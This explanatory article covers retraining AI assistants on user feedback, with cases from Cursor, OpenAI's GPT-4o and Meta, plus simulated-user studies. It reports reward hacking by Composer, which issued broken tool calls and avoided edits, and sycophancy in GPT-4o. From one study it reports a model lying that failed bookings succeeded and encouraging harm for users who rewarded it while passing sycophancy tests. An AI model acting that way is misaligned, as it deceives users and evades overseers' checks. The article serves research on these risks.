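Some companies retrain language models on users' reactions, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit or a chatbot user clicks thumbs-up. Training on these reactions as rewards, unlike training on watch times, can keep changing a model long after its replies stop improving.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains this model on accepted and rejected suggestions from over 400 million requests a day.

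The aim was to show fewer unwanted suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had used a separate small model to hide suggestions with a low score. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself with a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

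0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, they therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

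This loop may have a frozen error, because programmers can't accept a suggestion that the model doesn't show. If the model almost stops offering some kind of edit, it gets almost no evidence about whether programmers would now welcome it, much as a police department gets little evidence about crime in an area it never patrols. Some randomness in the model's choices would prevent this, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how much randomness the live model keeps.

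### Why fresh data force frequent deployment

The Tab model learns by a policy gradient method. Let s be the state of the code, a the model's action (a particular suggestion or none), π(a|s) the probability of that action, and R the reward. The gradient of the average reward is

E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)],

where the average is over actions drawn from the current model. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to the reward it earned.

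This has the same form as the second term in the gradient of the performative risk, the one that ordinary retraining leaves out. Cursor can compute it because the model makes the random choice, so the probabilities are known. But the formula covers only the immediate reaction, not slower changes such as programmers growing used to the model's style or writing different code because of it.

The formula also stops being valid as soon as the model changes, because the collected actions came from the old model. A team can reweight the old data, but that adds noise. If the old model made a suggestion 1% of the time and the new one makes it 50% of the time, each old example of that suggestion has to count 50 times. Jackson and colleagues therefore deploy each new version to get fresh data. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

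This conflicts with the case for waiting. If every training step needs a new deployment, a team that deploys monthly gets 12 steps a year, while one that deploys every five hours gets about 1,750. But the faster team releases about 34 versions a week, so it can't test any of them for a full week before replacing it. Slow effects, such as a bug that surfaces months after an edit, appear too late to stop the version that caused them.

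A team can avoid the conflict by training a reward model on users' reactions, which allows many steps per deployment. But the assistant can then exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. It edits files and runs commands on the programmer's instructions. In a post that Daily Dose of Data Science places in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe retraining it as often as every five hours:

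1. Collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Convert the users' responses into rewards and update the model's weights.
3. Run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. Deploy the new version if it passes, and begin again.

The damping comes mainly from the large batches, which reduce noise, and the tests, which can block a bad version. The post doesn't mention a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The tests compare each new version with the previous one, so they could miss a decline spread over many versions if each drop is too small to count as a regression.

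In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error. The rise in lasting edits is also ambiguous, because a model can raise this share by avoiding difficult edits.

Composer did learn to avoid them. Its training had two loopholes:

- Composer has to issue tool calls to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and the model began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.
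- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write could not be penalised. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Monitoring showed the editing rate falling sharply, and Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it.

The first loophole made a broken call better than trying a task the model would probably fail. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. Trying a task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average. A broken call in effect earns 0, because the example is discarded and has no effect on training, so it is the better choice on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. If a broken call earns −1 instead, trying is never worse. The Tab model intentionally gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, because nobody asked for a suggestion, whereas a Composer user has asked for the work.

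Smaller steps would only have delayed these failures, and more data of the same kind would not have helped, because the reward reinforced the wrong behavior.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because real users want their tasks done and each exploit therefore serves as a bug report. This is plausible for code, which often visibly fails. However, according to the post, the excess of clarifying questions was found by monitoring the editing rate. The argument also depends on users disliking the exploit, and they may not dislike flattery.

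According to the post, users will probably check in less often as tasks get longer. If a user judges a task ten hours after it starts and Cursor deploys a new version every five hours, the feedback is about a model that is two versions old. Cursor would have to update less often or train on older data.

Cursor attributes its later Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. In July 2026, SpaceXAI released the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). On November 30, Cursor became Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs.

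### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback involved much less frequent retraining. Over about a year, to the end of April 2025, the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, each involving new training with several reward signals. The last update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

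OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, including some involving memory and newer data, the added reward weakened the primary reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

A modest change in the weight given to user feedback can greatly change how often a model flatters. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than the alternatives on the primary reward and 2 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has 25% of the total weight, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points lower overall. If feedback has 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, a flattering reply that the reference model gives 10% of the time would be given about 1% of the time at the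 lower feedback weight and 45% at the higher one.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. Those results were weak evidence, since training had partly optimised for the thumbs-up clicks that the A/B test counted.

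Accounts differ on how clear the internal warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly preferred it because users in the A/B test came back more often.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

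OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, and in some cases an early trial with volunteers. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with replies that people enjoy now and regret later, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and the assistant can influence it too.

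### A feedback loop or one bad update?

Most of the GPT-4o failure happened in a single update. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data came from a loop, because users had been rating ChatGPT's own replies. But the flattering version was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI doesn't describe training any successor on the reactions to it. Growing swings or a runaway over many rounds of retraining therefore can't explain the failure. One round of training on perfectly stable data could have produced the same model if the rewards had the same weights.

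The company's decisions may have created a slower feedback loop. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. A company that repeatedly keeps the model version people return to most can favour flattery, even if training doesn't reward return visits. Krueger and colleagues found this selection effect in simulation.

The rollback worked like a restart from a reference model and had the usual weakness of that method, which is that the reference can also be wrong. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had sycophancy problems. The rollback removed the sudden change, but the company still needed a separate measure of how sycophantic a model should be.

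### Meta's tests with live users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), published by Meta, reports a controlled test of how much weight to give user reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, called a Love Reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward. The helpfulness and safety rewards had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a KL penalty kept each version close to the original. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

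| Weight on Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% gain amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

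The model learned to say goodbye because replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, which people often leave at the end of a conversation. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. The reward model had looked excellent before this training, because across ten earlier chatbot versions its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. But Meta had not trained those versions to get hearts, so their training had not favored replies that the reward model scored too highly.

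This was one round of training, so it doesn't show whether a second round, with reactions to the new goodbyes, would have corrected or strengthened the habit.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta project, which produced 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. Eight of them followed the public launch in July 2024, roughly one a month. Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users chatted.

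Paid annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. The reference for the KL penalty was an average of the initial model and later ones, so it moved slowly. The researchers kept predictions of user reactions out of the reinforcement learning because these predictions were too easy to exploit. For instance, users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The researchers used the predictions only to help choose example replies for an earlier training stage.

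The failure came with version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. One trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the measure of how regularly people used the model rose by only 0.05%, and the measure of how much active users chatted fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning and aims to keep the new version's win rate below 65%.

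That limit works like a maximum step size, but it applies to changes in the replies instead of the parameters. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. But the team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 used too many emojis, so it's unclear how much the limit contributed to the recovery.

Nie and colleagues found a feedback loop in the data by tracking emoji use. In a separate experiment, they removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Previous versions of the model wrote many of those turns, so one version's habits can pass to the next even when they are not rewarded. To counter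 this, Meta cleans the conversations before training on them.

The project also produced direct evidence for using fresh data. Two models started from the same version, but one was trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The model trained on newer prompts did 10.6% better on how much active users chatted and 1.6% better on how regularly people used it.

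Reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats 61% of the time for that month, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, for October and November. The new model versions may have caused part of this drop, though the product was changing too.

All these tests measure engagement, so they can show that the loop keeps producing what Meta rewards, but not whether people benefit from chatting more.

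### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Experiments that could harm real people have to use simulated users. In an early example, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards. In each round, other language models played users who talked to the latest version and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

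Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users rated it badly for admitting the error. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted approval. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then found no difference between it and the original model.

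The training already included two forms of damping. The learning rate fell by a tenth each round, so the rates for all rounds could never add up to more than ten times the first. The training method also pulled the model toward a reference. These usual settings did not prevent the harm, and the researchers didn't vary either one to test whether stronger damping would have worked.

They tested two other remedies. Replacing up to 75% of the training data with standard safety data improved scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful advice. In the simple loop, a 75% share of uninfluenced data would settle all three test cases, because the added data concern the same quantity as the rest. Safety data about other conversations, however, don't contradict what a model has learned to do with a few particular users.

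The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. In other tasks, the assistant became openly harmful even though it had trained only on borderline conversations that passed the filter.

The simulated users had fixed dispositions, so the model could change which conversations it was trained on but not what the users wanted. Real users might notice the harm and complain, or they might come to depend on the assistant.

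### Learning from what users write next

More recent methods learn from users' words instead of their clicks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on users' conversation histories and the corrections they write. It reports clear improvements over strong baselines, but it used a fixed dataset and left continual updating to future work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as a hint about how the model should have replied, then trains the model to reply that way without the hint. On logged conversations from the public WildChat dataset, this improved alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. Neither paper used its trained model to generate data for another round of training, so the results provide little evidence about whether repeated retraining would stabilize.

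*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a repeated loop in which a model learns from written descriptions of outcomes and errors encountered in deployment. The method needs no numerical reward, so it avoids rewards like Composer's, which made doing nothing safer than trying. Written feedback can still favour flattery.

Tools for running live loops are also becoming widely available. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that resembles Cursor's Tab loop and includes an A/B test before release. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* reports that Princeton researchers have built a framework that retrains an agent in the background while its owner talks to it. An owner with a single agent has no comparison group, and when a model adapts to one person, there is no feedback from other users to offset that person's bad habits.

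### Which damping methods have live evidence

Companies use several forms of damping on live assistants, but their published experiments rarely isolate the effect of any of them.

| Method | Live assistants | Other evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Meta limited the change per version after one failure, without a comparison group | Shrinking steps did not prevent manipulation in simulation |
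| Penalty toward a reference | Meta used it in both projects but reported no live test of its strength | Experiments on small models, with mixed results for updated references |
| Less frequent retraining | Newer prompts beat older ones at Meta; no test compared intervals | Mostly theory |
| Randomisation | Routine for A/B tests and for choosing replies; no test of stable mixtures | Theory that excludes neural networks |
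| Modelling the response | Covers immediate reactions only | Theory and small simulations |
| Data from outside the loop | Annotators supplied Meta's main reward, but no test isolated the effect | Safety data largely failed in simulation |

The best evidence from live systems concerns the reward itself. In Meta's test of three weights, a lower weight on user reactions limited both the gain and the side effects. Cursor's fixes show that correcting a reward can reverse unwanted behaviour. A team that trains on user feedback should therefore check what the reward favours before adjusting the step size or the retraining interval.

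To compare two penalties or two retraining intervals properly, a company would have to run a separate loop for each group of users over many rounds and train each model only on its own group's data. If both models trained on everyone's data, each would learn from data the other had influenced. An ordinary A/B test is not enough because it compares finished models. The company would also need to measure an outcome that neither loop rewards, such as whether the code still works months later.
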